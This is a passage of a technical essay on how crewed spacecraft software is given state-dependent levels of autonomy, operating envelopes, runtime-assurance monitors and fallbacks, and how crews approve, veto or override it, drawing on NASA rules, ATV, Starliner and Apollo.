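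The zones also determine who is in command. A 1994 decision allowed visiting craft to be flown from their own control centres, so two teams may be directing two vehicles that are about to meet. Lane notes that the command structure must be unified at some point, and lists a clear transition of authority among the purposes of the ellipsoid. An envelope for a function on a crewed vehicle needs an equally clear transition if control passes from Houston to the crew at its boundary.

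### Certified envelopes and flight rules

NASA also defines an envelope for the whole vehicle. The rules in Bayt, which cover deep-space vehicles other than Orion and its rocket, allow a human-rated vehicle to operate only within set parameters for its "design reference missions", model missions that each represent a class of real ones. Before every flight, the programme manager must verify that the vehicle will stay within this certified envelope. If a change takes the vehicle outside the envelope, NASA must certify the parts that the change affects.

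Planners use launch commit criteria and flight rules to keep a vehicle inside its limits during a mission, because a certificate alone cannot do this. Launch commit criteria are the conditions that must hold before a rocket may launch, and flight rules are decisions agreed before flight about what to do in given situations.

The Saturn V countdown shows how such a criterion can change within seconds. If somebody turned off the power switch for the emergency detection system in the last three minutes, the countdown stopped. If they did so after the command to ignite the engines, the launch was canceled for the day. But according to NASA's flight manual, the switch lost this effect in the last 50 milliseconds, when the launch could no longer be stopped. The rocket would then leave without its automatic abort system, and the crew would have to start any abort themselves.

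How well a flight rule works depends on how well its writers understood the situation. On 12 December 1965, a plug dropped out of the tail of the Gemini VI rocket too early and started a clock that should have started at liftoff. The detection system sensed no upward movement and shut down the engines. Herbella and colleagues recount that the rules now required the two astronauts to eject, since nobody could be sure whether the rocket was still secure on the pad. Wally Schirra had felt no motion and correctly decided to stay. The rocket flew three days later.

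Schirra had evidence that the rule did not take into account. Software applying the same rule would have ejected both men from an intact rocket, unless its designers had given it a way to sense motion and a basis for ranking that reading above the clock's. A rule written for software therefore needs to include the quality of the data as one of its conditions. One good outcome does not show that crews should ignore flight rules, because a rocket that had lifted slightly and settled back could have killed both men.

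### One specification for level and envelope

A level and an envelope can be combined in one specification. Let $f$ be a function and $x$ the state of the vehicle and crew, meaning the current values of the relevant variables. The permitted level is then

$$L(f,x)=\begin{cases}L_{\text{in}}(f,x) & \text{if } x \text{ is inside the envelope } E_f\\[2pt] L_{\text{out}}(f) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

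Here $L_{\text{out}}(f)$ is a lower level that the designers stated in advance. The level inside the envelope can vary too, since software may need more freedom when the crew are asleep. The vehicle's estimate of $x$ is never perfect, so if the software cannot establish that it is inside the envelope, it has to operate as if it were outside.

On the Saturn V, the state of the flight determined when astronauts could use a switch to take over steering from the rocket's own computer. They could do so at any time while the rocket coasted. While its engines burned, the switch worked only after the computer had detected a failure in its guidance reference.

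Waiting for a person's approval suits a function that can do harm only by acting. If a function must respond to a hazard, delay can also do harm, so a lower level of autonomy is not always safer. For such a function, the designers also have to specify what the vehicle does while it waits, even if it only sounds an alarm.

### Isolating a leaking module

An invented vehicle with powered hatches shows how the specification works. It has several modules and a docked capsule in which the crew can return to Earth. The function $f$ is closing the hatch of a module that is losing air. Its envelope has three conditions:

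- The working sensors agree that there is a leak and which module it is in.
- Everyone on board is outside that module.
- The crew can still reach the capsule after the hatch closes.

Outside the envelope, the software falls to level 3. The alarm sounds at every level. The numbers below are from NASA's "act" column.

| State $x$ | Level $L(f,x)$ | If nobody responds | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold, crew awake | 5 | The hatch closes when the veto window ends. | The crew can check the diagnosis, but the leak may not wait for them. |
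| All conditions hold, crew asleep in other modules | 6 | The hatch has already closed. | People who have just woken are poor judges, and the module is empty. |
| A crew member inside the module, or missing from the count | 3 | The hatch stays open. | Closing it could kill someone. |
| A failed pressure sensor, with the others in disagreement | 3 | The hatch stays open. | The leak may not exist. |
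| No contact with Earth | No change | The other conditions decide. | The crew's survival must not depend on a radio link. |

If more than one row applies, the lowest level applies. Suppose the crew are asleep in other modules, which would permit level 6, but the pressure sensors give conflicting readings and the radio is out. The conflicting readings limit the function to level 3, and the radio outage does not change that. The vehicle wakes the crew and leaves the hatch open until one of them approves closing it.

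A fixed level 3, as in the questionnaire example, fails if the whole crew is asleep and the air will not last. Making the level depend on the state solves this without giving the software the same freedom all day. This approach relies on the alarm, and Bayt requires that a warning of a critical fault reach the crew wherever they are, soon enough for the fault's time to effect. The crew can still reverse the decision after the hatch has closed, although a large pressure difference may force them to let air back into the module first.

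If one of three sensors fails, the software's level of autonomy need not change, because the two good ones can still agree. If those two disagree, the software has no majority to follow. Pressure sensors, however many there are, can detect a leak but not locate it while the hatches are open, because air flows towards the leak and the pressure falls throughout the vehicle. The software needs other evidence, such as airflow through the hatchways, before it can choose which hatch to close.

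Losing contact with Earth deprives the crew of advice, but under Bayt's rule on independence from Earth, it should not reduce what the software may do. A design that let only flight controllers approve closing the hatch would break that rule, because the software could not get approval while the link was down.

### A crew member behind the hatch

The hardest state is the one in which someone is inside the leaking module. Bayt defines a catastrophic event as one that could kill or permanently disable a crew member. Shutting the hatch on that person meets the definition, and so does leaving it open until everyone runs out of air. The requirement that a vehicle be able to isolate catastrophic faults therefore does not determine what the software should do.

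The level of autonomy determines what the software does when nobody responds. At level 5, it closes the hatch unless someone objects, and a crew member unconscious in the leaking module cannot object to being shut in. At level 3, it leaves the hatch open unless someone approves closing it. This protects the unconscious crew member, but the whole crew could die if the others are unconscious too.

For a slow leak, level 3 is clearly better. The alarm sounds, the person leaves or a crewmate pulls them out, and somebody closes the hatch. If a leak is so fast that the whole crew would pass out before a rescue could succeed, waiting for approval might kill four people instead of one. A designer could add a last resort, in which the software closes the hatch if the pressure drops to a set value and nobody has responded.

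The case against the last resort is that the software would have to judge the pressure, the location of the leak and the reason for the crew's silence all correctly. The crew may be silent because they are busy with a rescue. An error would kill someone whom the crew could have saved, or who was in no danger. The case for it depends on a leak that is very large and very rare. Without good evidence that the software can recognise such a leak, level 3 is the better default. But this is a judgement about whose life to risk, and the programme should make it openly before the flight, with the crew's knowledge.

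Approval needs its own safeguard. Bayt requires that one operator error not cause a catastrophe, even when part of the system has already failed. A design that let a single button press seal the hatch on a colleague would break that rule. A second, separate confirmation would satisfy it but add a few seconds.

Hardware can make the dilemma rarer. Reserve air slows the fall in pressure, and a breathing mask in every module gives the person inside more time. NASA's rules do not let designers count emergency masks or pressure suits as protection against the original failure, because they limit the harm from the failure but cannot prevent it. A designer would still want them in this case.

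### How wide to make the envelope

A narrow envelope hands control back often. If the function has seven independent conditions and each holds 99 per cent of the time, all seven hold together only

$$0.99^7 \approx 93.2\%$$

of the time. The software is outside its envelope for the remaining 6.8 per cent, or about 98 minutes a day. A badge system that regularly loses track of one astronaut could have this effect by itself, since the leak software must treat a missing person as someone in danger.

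The conditions that define an envelope are seldom independent, which may be worse than if they were. Debris that punctures a module may also cut a sensor cable and disable a radio. Several conditions then fail together, and the software loses its authority to act during the emergency it was designed for. The average time spent outside the envelope is a poor measure of this risk. Designers need to know how often the software would be outside its envelope when the fault it is meant to handle occurs.

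A broad envelope avoids some of these hand-backs but is harder to verify. Seven variables with three possible values each give 2,187 combinations, and with four values each they give 16,384. Engineers do not have to test every combination, but they need a reason for each group they skip. Bayt expects flight and ground tests to show that analytical models can predict how the vehicle performs at the edges of its operating envelope. Normal flights stay away from those edges, so years of flying could fail to show whether the models are accurate there.

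The station's approach zones involve the same compromise. A larger zone has more safety margin but takes up more space, while in a small one a slight change in the analysis could create a safety problem. Radio range and the distances at which spacecraft switch navigation sensors also constrain the zone's size. Lane advises analysing only what is needed, which is sensible if the vehicle can stay in the analysed corridor, but a leak can develop in ways the analysis did not cover.

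Designers of abort systems face a related choice about what should trigger an abort. *Commercial Crew Abort System Design Evolution and Validation* (2015) distinguishes designing in "failure space" from designing in "success space". In failure space, engineers base the abort limits on how a failing rocket behaves. The paper warns that if they misunderstand a type of failure, the system may not abort when it should, and that it has to wait for a failure's effects to appear, which loses milliseconds the crew may need. In success space, engineers base the limits on how a healthy rocket behaves, which catches failures nobody predicted but may also mistake a harmless oddity for a failure.

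How wide the operating envelope should be depends mainly on whether a person could take over in time. If the crew have hours to deal with a fault, a narrow envelope gives them some extra work. If the fault would take effect before anyone could respond, returning control to the crew has the same result as doing nothing, so the envelope has to cover every state in which the fault is likely.

### Borrowing the ODD without adopting it

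No space agency or space standard is known to have formally adopted the operational design domain for crewed spacecraft. Bayt defines "autonomous-from-Earth" but not "operational design domain". Europe's space standards use their own levels of on-board autonomy, which GMV's *Autonomy in Space Systems* summarises.

Researchers have instead borrowed from driving, as Baker and Phillips did for their levels of satellite autonomy. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification*, whose authors include staff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Johnson Space Center, draws on self-driving vehicles, aviation and other fields to build trust in lunar robots step by step. It also allows for a system's level of autonomy to change during a mission. Both are proposals that no programme has to follow, and the involvement of NASA staff does not make the lunar method NASA policy.

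Formal adoption of the ODD would require a definition in a binding document, a duty to write an ODD for each function, and a reviewer with the power to refuse approval if the evidence fell short. NASA already has such a reviewer for the vehicle as a whole. It also accepts much of the reasoning behind the ODD. After a workshop on autonomy in science missions, NASA reported that the technology required depends on the function, the destination, the type of vehicle and the acceptable risk.

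The practical difference is that NASA's certified envelope applies to a vehicle and its reference missions, whereas an ODD applies to a single feature. For example, a lunar lander on an approved mission with a disputed pressure reading in one cabin is inside its certified envelope but outside the envelope for closing that cabin's hatch. A flight rule might cover this case, but only if someone anticipated it. NASA could ensure that such cases are covered, without adopting the driving industry's term, by requiring a table of $L(f,x)$ for every function that can act without approval and checking it at the same readiness review as the vehicle's certificate.

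## Detecting that software has left its envelope, and what happens next

A table of permitted levels helps in flight only if the software can work out which row applies. It has to do so continuously, in five steps:

1. Estimate the state of the vehicle and crew from sensors, clocks and earlier commands.
2. Compare the estimate with the envelope.
3. Predict whether the vehicle will soon cross the boundary, even if it is inside now.
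4. Choose a fallback that is safe in the current phase of flight.
5. Tell the crew what has happened and what the software is doing about it.

An error in the estimate passes through every later step. The software may then respond correctly to a situation that does not exist.

### Fault detection, isolation and recovery

Most spacecraft already do part of this through fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cooling pump. If the pump's current exceeds a limit, the software switches the pump off and starts a spare. The current is the estimated state, the limit is the edge of the pump's envelope, and the spare is the fallback. The software makes no predictions, which is acceptable if the equipment can go without cooling for the moment it takes to change pumps.

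Bayt requires a crewed vehicle to isolate and recover from faults that would otherwise be catastrophic, but accepts that this will sometimes be impossible. If the software cannot restore a function, isolating the fault should at least prevent the catastrophe. He defines a fault as any undesired state of the system, so a vehicle can have a fault even when no part has broken.

The same rule stops all cooling if the spare has already failed. Dempsey and his co-authors, who were NASA flight directors for Boeing's Starliner capsule, found in training that the capsule's automation could power off the last working unit of a redundant system. Controllers therefore learned to block individual steps.

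Blocking a step had its own risks. Dempsey and colleagues report that in one simulated return to Earth, controllers blocked a step that a failure had made unworkable. The software had been using that step's trigger as its signal to wait. Without that trigger, it went straight on to the next commands and began to configure the capsule for entry too early, and the team had to undo the changes by hand. People who supervise such software need to know what it is waiting for as well as what it has done. For Starliner, one flight controller tracked the automation's progress and predicted where it might get stuck.

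### Runtime assurance

A fixed limit on one reading suits a pump, but whether a thruster command is safe depends on the vehicle's position and speed. Runtime assurance therefore checks each command against the vehicle's situation. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a common arrangement with a main controller, a simple monitor, a backup controller and a switch. The main controller may be complex software, a neural network or a person. In each control cycle:

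1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the vehicle's state after one cycle of that command.
3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
4. If so, the switch lets the command through unchanged. If not, it sends the backup's command instead.

The third step asks for more than the absence of a crash. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but no driver can save it. They define the *safe set* as the states from which the controller can keep the vehicle within its safety limits from then on. With $\hat{x}$ for the predicted state and $S$ for the safe set under the backup, the switching rule given by Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, is

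$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{main}} & \text{if } \hat{x}\in S\\[2pt] u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $u$ is the command that reaches the thrusters. The safe set is an operating envelope for the main controller, and its edge depends on what the backup can do.

The monitor can work without information about how the main controller reaches its decisions, so engineers can verify the monitor and backup thoroughly and need not repeat that work whenever they change the main software. Auto GCAS, the ground-avoidance system on fighter jets, uses this arrangement with a pilot as the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues caution that this arrangement should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

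*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks made during operation can replace verifying the backup in advance. Designers could then use more capable backups, but safety would depend more on the checks.

### A docking example

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship weighs 20 tonnes and brakes with four thrusters of 220 newtons each. Its greatest deceleration is $a = 880/20{,}000 = 0.044$ m/s². The backup's only job is to stop the ship at least 5 metres from the station. At distance $d$ and closing speed $v$, the ship is in the safe set if

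$$d - 5 \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A ship approaching a station at 1 metre per second needs 11.4 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least 16.4 metres away to keep a 5-metre margin. In this example, the main controller fails to slow the ship, and a monitor checks once a second. At 17 metres the ship can still stop in time, but by the next check it would be at 16 metres, too close to keep the margin. The monitor therefore switches away from the main controller at 17 metres, and the ship stops 5.6 metres from the station. If the monitor had waited until 10 metres, the ship would have hit the station at about 0.35 metres per second, even under full braking.

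The calculation is accurate only if the braking limit is. If two of the four thrusters have failed, the stopping distance doubles to 22.7 metres and the ship must start braking almost 28 metres out. A monitor still set for four thrusters would act too late, so it must take the vehicle's health as an input. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component still sends its regular "heartbeat" signal and that incoming readings are plausible.

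This rule would also prevent the ship from docking, so for the last stretch Dunlap and colleagues use a speed limit that falls as the ship gets closer but never reaches zero. In their simulated example, the limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.004 for every metre of distance, which allows 0.61 metres per second at 100 metres and 0.24 at 10.

The designer must also decide when the main controller regains control. If this happens as soon as the ship is safe again, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out thrusters. The backup can instead keep control until the ship has met a separate condition or a person has investigated. Another type of filter avoids abrupt switching by choosing the safe command closest to the one the main controller proposed, but it needs more computation. Dunlap and colleagues combine these options in stages: a filter that intervenes briefly, then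 a backup that keeps control, and finally a safe mode that turns the spacecraft towards the Sun for power.

### The independent monitor on Europe's cargo ship

The Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed cargo ship built for the European Space Agency (ESA), flew with a separate monitor of this kind. ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) describes a main computer of three identical machines, which ran about half of the ship's million lines of code. The monitor, called the Monitoring and Safing Unit, ran 15,000 lines and compared the ship's position and the main computer's performance with stored limits.

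If the monitor found a critical failure or an unsafe approach, it would cut off the main system, fire thrusters to move the ship away from the station and then turn the ship towards the Sun. The monitor had its own computers, software, batteries, sensors and thrusters, and shared only propellant with the main system. Its code was small enough for engineers to test all of it on hardware like the flight computer. A separate company also checked the monitor, and it went through further tests designed only to make it fail.

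The ship also had a monitoring function that checked the approach using different sensors from those used for steering. De Pasquale's *Atv Jules Verne* reports that in the last 250 metres, the ship steered by images of laser light reflected from the station, while the monitoring function measured distance and direction with laser pulses of another wavelength. Comparing the two could reveal errors in either, though both relied on reflectors mounted on the station.

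The first ATV, *Jules Verne*, had to demonstrate its escape manoeuvre before it could approach the station. ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008) reports that on 14 March, far from the station, the monitor shut down the normal control systems and fired the thrusters for 200 seconds, changing the spacecraft's speed by about 5.5 metres per second. Controllers then needed a lengthy procedure to bring the spacecraft out of survival mode, and a problem during that mode could have led to its loss.

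*Jules Verne* then flew two rehearsals near the station. In the first, it came within 3.5 kilometres and flew a gentler escape under its main system. In the second, it retreated, held its position and resumed on command, then came within 11 metres of the docking port. At 12 metres it was closing at less than 7 centimetres per second. The cargo ship in the docking example could stop from that speed in about 6 centimetres. *Jules Verne* docked on 3 April.

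These flights are strong evidence that the backup could move the ship away, but weaker evidence that the monitor would have recognised a real emergency, because no fault put the station in danger. According to ESA, the station's crew could also use a camera and separate range measurements and, as a last resort, order the ship to hold, retreat, escape or abort.

### Choosing a fallback for the phase of flight

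ATV could stop or back away because it approached slowly and in orbit. Other phases need other fallbacks.

| Fallback | What the vehicle does | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps its distance from the target | Approach to a station | It uses propellant and needs working sensors. |
| Retreat | Returns to an earlier hold point | Close approach | A navigation error could send it the wrong way. |
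| Safe mode | Runs only essential systems and waits for help | Coasting, far from any other vehicle | It may stop an engine or a manoeuvre that the vehicle needs. |
| Abort | Gives up the current phase and takes the crew to safety | Ascent, landing or rendezvous | It may be impossible to reverse, and carries risks of its own. |
| Continue | Finishes with the equipment that still works | The last seconds of a landing or a vital burn | Another failure may leave no backup. |

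A good fallback ends in a state the vehicle can maintain. Dunlap and colleagues use elliptical paths around the target spacecraft. In their equations, a vehicle can follow these paths indefinitely without fuel. A small disturbance can push a real spacecraft off such a path, so Hobbs and colleagues advise adding a controller that brings it back.

Switching off is the wrong fallback whenever the vehicle needs continuous control. In 2019, the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon after computer reboots shut down its engine during descent. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* also lists Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999 because its software mistook a sensor signal for touchdown and stopped the engine, the correct action on the ground, while the lander was still in the air.

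Bayt does not count emergency masks or launch aborts, such as escaping from an exploding rocket, as failure tolerance, though returning home early using the vehicle's normal systems may count.

### Starliner's wrong clock

On 20 December 2019, Starliner made its first orbital flight, without a crew. It was supposed to reach the International Space Station about a day later. Three programs called sequencers ran the mission, issuing commands when set conditions were met, such as a certain distance from the station or time since an earlier event.

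An Atlas V rocket released the capsule exactly where planned, but the capsule needed one more engine burn to reach a lasting orbit. This burn was the only event whose timing depended directly on the mission clock, which should have started from zero at liftoff.

Starliner set its clock from the rocket's. According to NASA, the rocket sets the correct launch time during the terminal count, the final part of the countdown, but a coding error made the capsule read the rocket's clock before then. The capsule's clock was therefore about 11 hours ahead. After separation, the software calculated that the times to turn the capsule for the burn and to start the burn had already passed.

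Controllers in Houston sent commands for their own burn, but radio interference kept breaking the link, so they could not synchronize the sequencers before the engines fired. The capsule began the burn with its solar panels facing the Sun instead of its engines pointed in the best direction, which wasted propellant. The controllers stopped the burn once the capsule had reached a safe altitude. By then it had slightly too little propellant to visit the station and return, so they called off the docking. The capsule landed in New Mexico about 49 hours after liftoff.

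Accounts differ on what used the propellant. Isaacman (2026), writing as NASA's administrator in *Message from Jared Isaacman*, attributes excessive thruster firings to the clock error and adds that ten thrusters were declared failed. Dempsey and colleagues emphasise the inefficient rescue burn, which also resulted from the clock error.

The failure prompted engineers to search the rest of the code during the flight. According to Insurance Journal (2020), hours before landing they found a second error that could have made the discarded service module hit the capsule. They corrected it in time. No one had found either error before launch, despite what Via Satellite (2020) describes as multiple safeguards. NASA classed the flight as a high-visibility close call.

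The burn software did what its designers intended for a capsule 11 hours into its mission. The envelope rule $L(f,x)$ could have been perfect, but the software applied it to the wrong state $x$. Checking that state against the envelope could not reveal the mistake, because the check used the same clock.

Checking the clock against the separation signal would have revealed the error, because a capsule that has just left its rocket cannot be 11 hours into its flight. Dempsey and colleagues say that the software had such cross-checks elsewhere but not at this point, and that Boeing would add them for the next flight. A separate monitor like ATV's would have helped only if it had its own time source.

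Even after a successful check, the software would have needed a fallback. It could not have waited for instructions, because the capsule needed a burn to stay in orbit. The fallback would have had to time the burn another way, perhaps from the capsule's measured position. In 2019, ground controllers provided that fallback over a bad radio link.

### When every computer makes the same error

Extra computers running the same code would not have saved the docking, because each would have read the same wrong clock. Engineers call this a common-mode software failure. Spacecraft often run identical programs on three or four computers and compare the results, which exposes a computer whose hardware has failed. If the program is wrong, all the computers produce the same wrong answer and the comparison does not detect the error.

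Prokop, a NASA software specialist, studied 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in aerospace. In 47 the software did something wrong, and in the other eight it stopped or fell badly behind. A simple timer can catch a program that stops responding, but catching a wrong command requires an independent estimate of the right one.

Restarting the software would seldom have helped. Prokop judged that it would have cleared three of the eight silent failures and one of the 47 wrong outputs, or about 7 per cent of all the incidents. A restarted program still contains the same mistake and may read the same bad data. These figures are better evidence about serious failures than everyday ones, and they probably understate the value of restarts, because a crash that a quick restart fixes may never be recorded as an incident.

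A program written separately by another team offers more protection, but the two may still share mistakes. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson in which several programs written from the same specification failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If two programs each failed independently on one input in 1,000, they would fail together on one in a million. But a mistake in the shared specification could make both fail on the same inputs, so they would fail together on one in 1,000.

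About 40 per cent of Prokop's incidents involved missing code, often because nobody had anticipated the situation. She therefore recommends that a backup have separate requirements and tests, which she considers more important than a different programming language. A NASA technical bulletin also recommends backups that are simpler than the main software and dissimilar to it, especially in their requirements and tests.

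Comparing dissimilar versions of a program makes losing a function more likely, because the system may shut the function down when the versions disagree, according to an aviation software standard quoted in *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (Prokop, 2022). Designers need to decide which program prevails in a disagreement, and stopping both is not an option for a lander's engine.

### NASA's three responses and its blackout zones

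Bayt sets out three ways to deal with a common-mode failure:

- **Tolerate it.** The vehicle has another way to perform the function, such as dissimilar software, and the hazard stays under control. NASA prefers this wherever possible.
- **Recover from it.** The crew, ground or vehicle restores the software before the failure causes a catastrophe. This is acceptable only if the time to effect is long enough.
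- **Accept the risk.** The programme explains why the other responses are impractical and what it has done to make the failure unlikely. NASA's technical authorities and the director of its Johnson Space Center must agree.

The third response covers what Bayt calls "blackout zones", phases of flight in which no available control or recovery is fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. Prokop names ascent, rendezvous and entry as the riskiest phases for common-mode failures, because they leave little time to respond.

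A blackout zone can be larger than you would expect from the restart time. Suppose a lander is descending straight towards the Moon at 50 metres per second when all its computers fail and the engine stops. Restarting them takes 45 seconds. In that time, lunar gravity (1.62 m/s²) accelerates the lander to 123 metres per second, and it falls 3.9 kilometres. If the engine can then slow it at 2 m/s², it needs another 3.8 kilometres to stop.

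The crew would survive a computer outage at 10 kilometres. At 5 kilometres, the computers would be working again before impact, but too late for the engine to stop the fall. At this speed, the blackout zone begins at about 7.7 kilometres.

If a dissimilar backup is already running and can take over within one second, the same lander needs only about 720 metres to stop. This removes most of the blackout zone, provided the backup does not contain the same error.

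## Crew approval, veto and manual override

The crew differ from a spacecraft's software more than any other backup does. An astronaut looking out of a window will not repeat a coding error, and may notice something that no programmer thought of. NASA's human-rating rules therefore give crews authority over software. Astronauts can use that authority only if they have enough time and working displays, and they may mistakenly override software that is right.

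### What NASA's rules require

Under the 2023 standard, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the vehicle where the mission depends on it or where doing so would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. NASA describes monitoring as the ability to determine where the vehicle is, what condition it is in and what it is doing. The standard does not require crew control of every function, so designers decide case by case, taking into account whether a person could do the job and react quickly enough.

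The override rule covers "higher level" automation, such as software that starts an abort or changes the vehicle's configuration. It exempts any switch to manual control that would itself be catastrophic. Engineers have to identify these exempt cases before the flight, because nobody can work them out during an emergency. In a launch abort, the crew cannot undo the separation, so they need a way to switch off the automatic trigger before the software acts, as the Saturn V crews had.

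The crew must also be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude by hand. When its flight controls have no failures, the spacecraft must score between 1 and 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale, which rates handling from 1 (best) to 10. NASA may accept a worse score if the manoeuvre is inherently difficult or something has broken.

Bayt repeats these requirements for lunar landers and other deep-space vehicles. The 2023 standard has no rules of its own for approval prompts or veto windows, though it incorporates separate standards on human factors. A programme could therefore run a function at level 3, 5 or 6 in NASA's "act" column and comply, as long as the crew kept the required control.

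### Why choosing from a menu is not manual control

Three systems usually steer a spacecraft. Navigation estimates where the vehicle is and how fast it is moving, guidance computes a path, and flight control fires the thrusters or moves the engines to follow that path. Under NASA's rules, a design that limits the crew to options generated by guidance does not provide manual control.

An error in guidance can affect every option the computer offers. In the launch-abort example from NASA's questionnaire, the computer selected Morón when a well-informed person would have selected Zaragoza. If the computer had offered a menu of the sites it considered reachable, Zaragoza might not have been on it.

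The Apollo lunar lander let its commander redirect the software or take over the steering. During the approach, the computer displayed an angle, and the commander looked along marks on his window at that angle to see where the software was taking him. He could nudge the hand controller to move the target, and the software then flew to the new one. Moving the target would not be enough to satisfy today's rule, because the software still chose the path, but the ability to take over the steering would.

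NASA accepts a minimum form of manual control that bypasses only guidance. It considers an independent flight control system the most robust form. The difference matters when something other than guidance has failed, as the definitions imply:

| Failure | Minimum manual control | Independent manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance chooses a bad path. | The crew can fly a different one. | The crew can fly a different one. |
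| Navigation has the wrong position. | The crew can steer, but need another way to judge position and speed. | The crew can steer without the faulty system. |
| Flight control sends the wrong commands. | The crew's commands go through the same faulty system. | The crew can bypass it. |
| Thrusters fail. | The crew have only the thrusters that still work. | The crew have only the thrusters that still work. |

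The standard makes an exception for the first part of a launch from Earth, up to about 100,000 feet (30 kilometres). A rocket in thick air has to stay close to a narrow path or it may overheat or break up, and the crew typically get the limits of that path only from the guidance system. An astronaut who took over could only follow the same instructions as the autopilot. The exception applies to steering, and the crew must still be able to start an abort.

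Manual control is also impossible under parachutes, because the spacecraft has no active control for the crew to take over.

### Approval by habit

An approval prompt should show what the software proposes, the evidence for it, and what will happen if nobody answers. An astronaut can then check the proposal against another instrument before agreeing.

Crew approval is a weaker check when the software is good, because most of its proposals are correct. Suppose a crew receive 200 prompts during a mission, of which two are wrong. After approving 100 correct proposals in a row, they have little reason to read the next one carefully. If they now check only one prompt in ten, they have at best a 10 per cent chance of catching any particular mistake. The function is nominally at level 3 but operates close to level 6 with a short delay. Later experiments on complacency offer some evidence of how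 often this happens.

Crews are less likely to treat an approval prompt as routine if it appears only for serious actions. Bayt also ranks the ways to deal with human error: prevent it, then make it less likely and easier to correct, then limit the harm. For an engine burn, the software could refuse to accept approval while the vehicle is pointing the wrong way, and show the predicted orbit before asking for confirmation. The crew could also have a switch that stops the burn partway through.

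An approval can also arrive too late to be valid. A spacecraft in low Earth orbit travels at about 7.7 kilometres per second, so if an astronaut approves a burn three minutes after the planned time, the vehicle is almost 1,400 kilometres further along its orbit. The software should withdraw an expired proposal and calculate a new one, even though the crew must then approve the new one.

### A veto window that is too short

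For a veto to be informed, the veto window $W$ has to satisfy

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{reach}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{press}} < W$$

Suppose an astronaut needs 4 seconds to notice the message, 5 to reach the display, 12 to compare it with a second instrument and 2 to press the button, for a total of 23 seconds. If the veto window is 20 seconds, the software acts while the astronaut is still checking, and the flight log shows no objection.

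Astronauts who know that the veto window is short may veto first and investigate afterwards. This is reasonable for them, but it defeats the purpose of letting the software act unless the crew objects, because the software then loses its authority whenever somebody is unsure. Designers could provide two buttons, one to reject the action and one to hold it. If a fault leaves 40 seconds for a decision, a hold could extend a 20-second veto window to 40 seconds but no further.

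Designers also have to specify how long a veto lasts. 737 MAX pilots could stop MCAS with their trim switches, but only for a few seconds at a time. Having to keep vetoing the same action adds to the crew's work in an emergency, and one missed veto lets the action through. A better rule is that a rejected action stays rejected until the crew ask for it or the evidence changes substantially.

Silence is the hardest response to interpret because it may mean that the crew agree, that they are unconscious, or that the message never appeared. The software can at least rule out the last possibility by starting the countdown only after it confirms that the alarm sounded and the veto button works. If the hazard leaves too little time for that check, the function probably belongs at level 6.

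### Taking over without a usable display

An override begins with a handover, in which the crew disengage part of the automation, their controls become active, and the display confirms what they now control. Each step can go wrong. If the hand controller is off centre when it becomes active, the vehicle may lurch. If an astronaut takes over attitude but believes they also have the throttle, there may be nobody managing the engine as they expect.

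NASA warns that nobody can fly a spacecraft safely or accurately by hand without information about its state and the effect of each command. The information can come from instruments, video, telemetry or windows, and NASA requires engineers to check in a cockpit setting that it is good enough.

The fault that forces the crew to take over from the software may also affect their displays. If one computer runs both guidance and the screens, a crash disables both. Wrong data are worse than a blank screen because the crew may believe them. On Starliner's 2019 flight, a display that took its time from the capsule's clock would have shown the same wrong time that the software was using. The crew need at least one source of information that does not pass through the system they are overriding, even if it is only a window and a stopwatch.

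### Hand flying on Apollo

Neil Armstrong took over from the software during the first Moon landing in July 1969, when he saw that it was steering the lander toward a crater surrounded by boulders. The lander's radar measured height and speed but could not detect boulders. Armstrong flew past them and landed on smoother ground.

The commanders of the other five Apollo landings also landed manually. The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, an opinion essay critical of SpaceX's lunar lander, cites a NASA inspector general's report for this record and says that backup manual controls "had to be engaged" each time. That wording is fair for Apollo 11 but overstates the record as a whole, because commanders trained to take over near the surface and expected to do so. No crew let the software complete a landing, so nobody knows how many of the six automatic landings would have failed.

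The Apollo landings were only partly manual. The commander tilted the vehicle with a hand controller and changed its rate of descent with a switch, while the computer adjusted the throttle and fired the thrusters. The landings are therefore good evidence that trained people can choose a landing spot and fly to it with a computer's help, but no evidence that they could have landed if the computer had failed.

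### Starliner in 2024 and Artemis II in 2026

On 6 June 2024, five of Starliner's 28 thrusters malfunctioned as Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams approached the International Space Station on the capsule's first crewed flight. Starliner could no longer move forward towards the station and had weaker control of pitch and yaw, according to The Space Review's report on the later investigation.

Wilmore flew part of the approach by hand. He later said that controllers in Houston asked him to take his hands off the controls while they restarted thrusters, and that the software completed the docking. According to Payload, four of the five thrusters recovered. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, even though the team regained control before docking and nobody was hurt.

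Tribou, in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety*, credits manual control with helping the astronauts counter the failures. Manual control could not replace the missing thrust, but it let the crew manage the capsule while the ground worked on a repair. The recovery supports keeping a pilot able to fly when equipment fails in a combination that the automation cannot handle well. It is weak evidence that a pilot alone can rescue a failing vehicle, because it depended on the crew, the ground and the software in turn.

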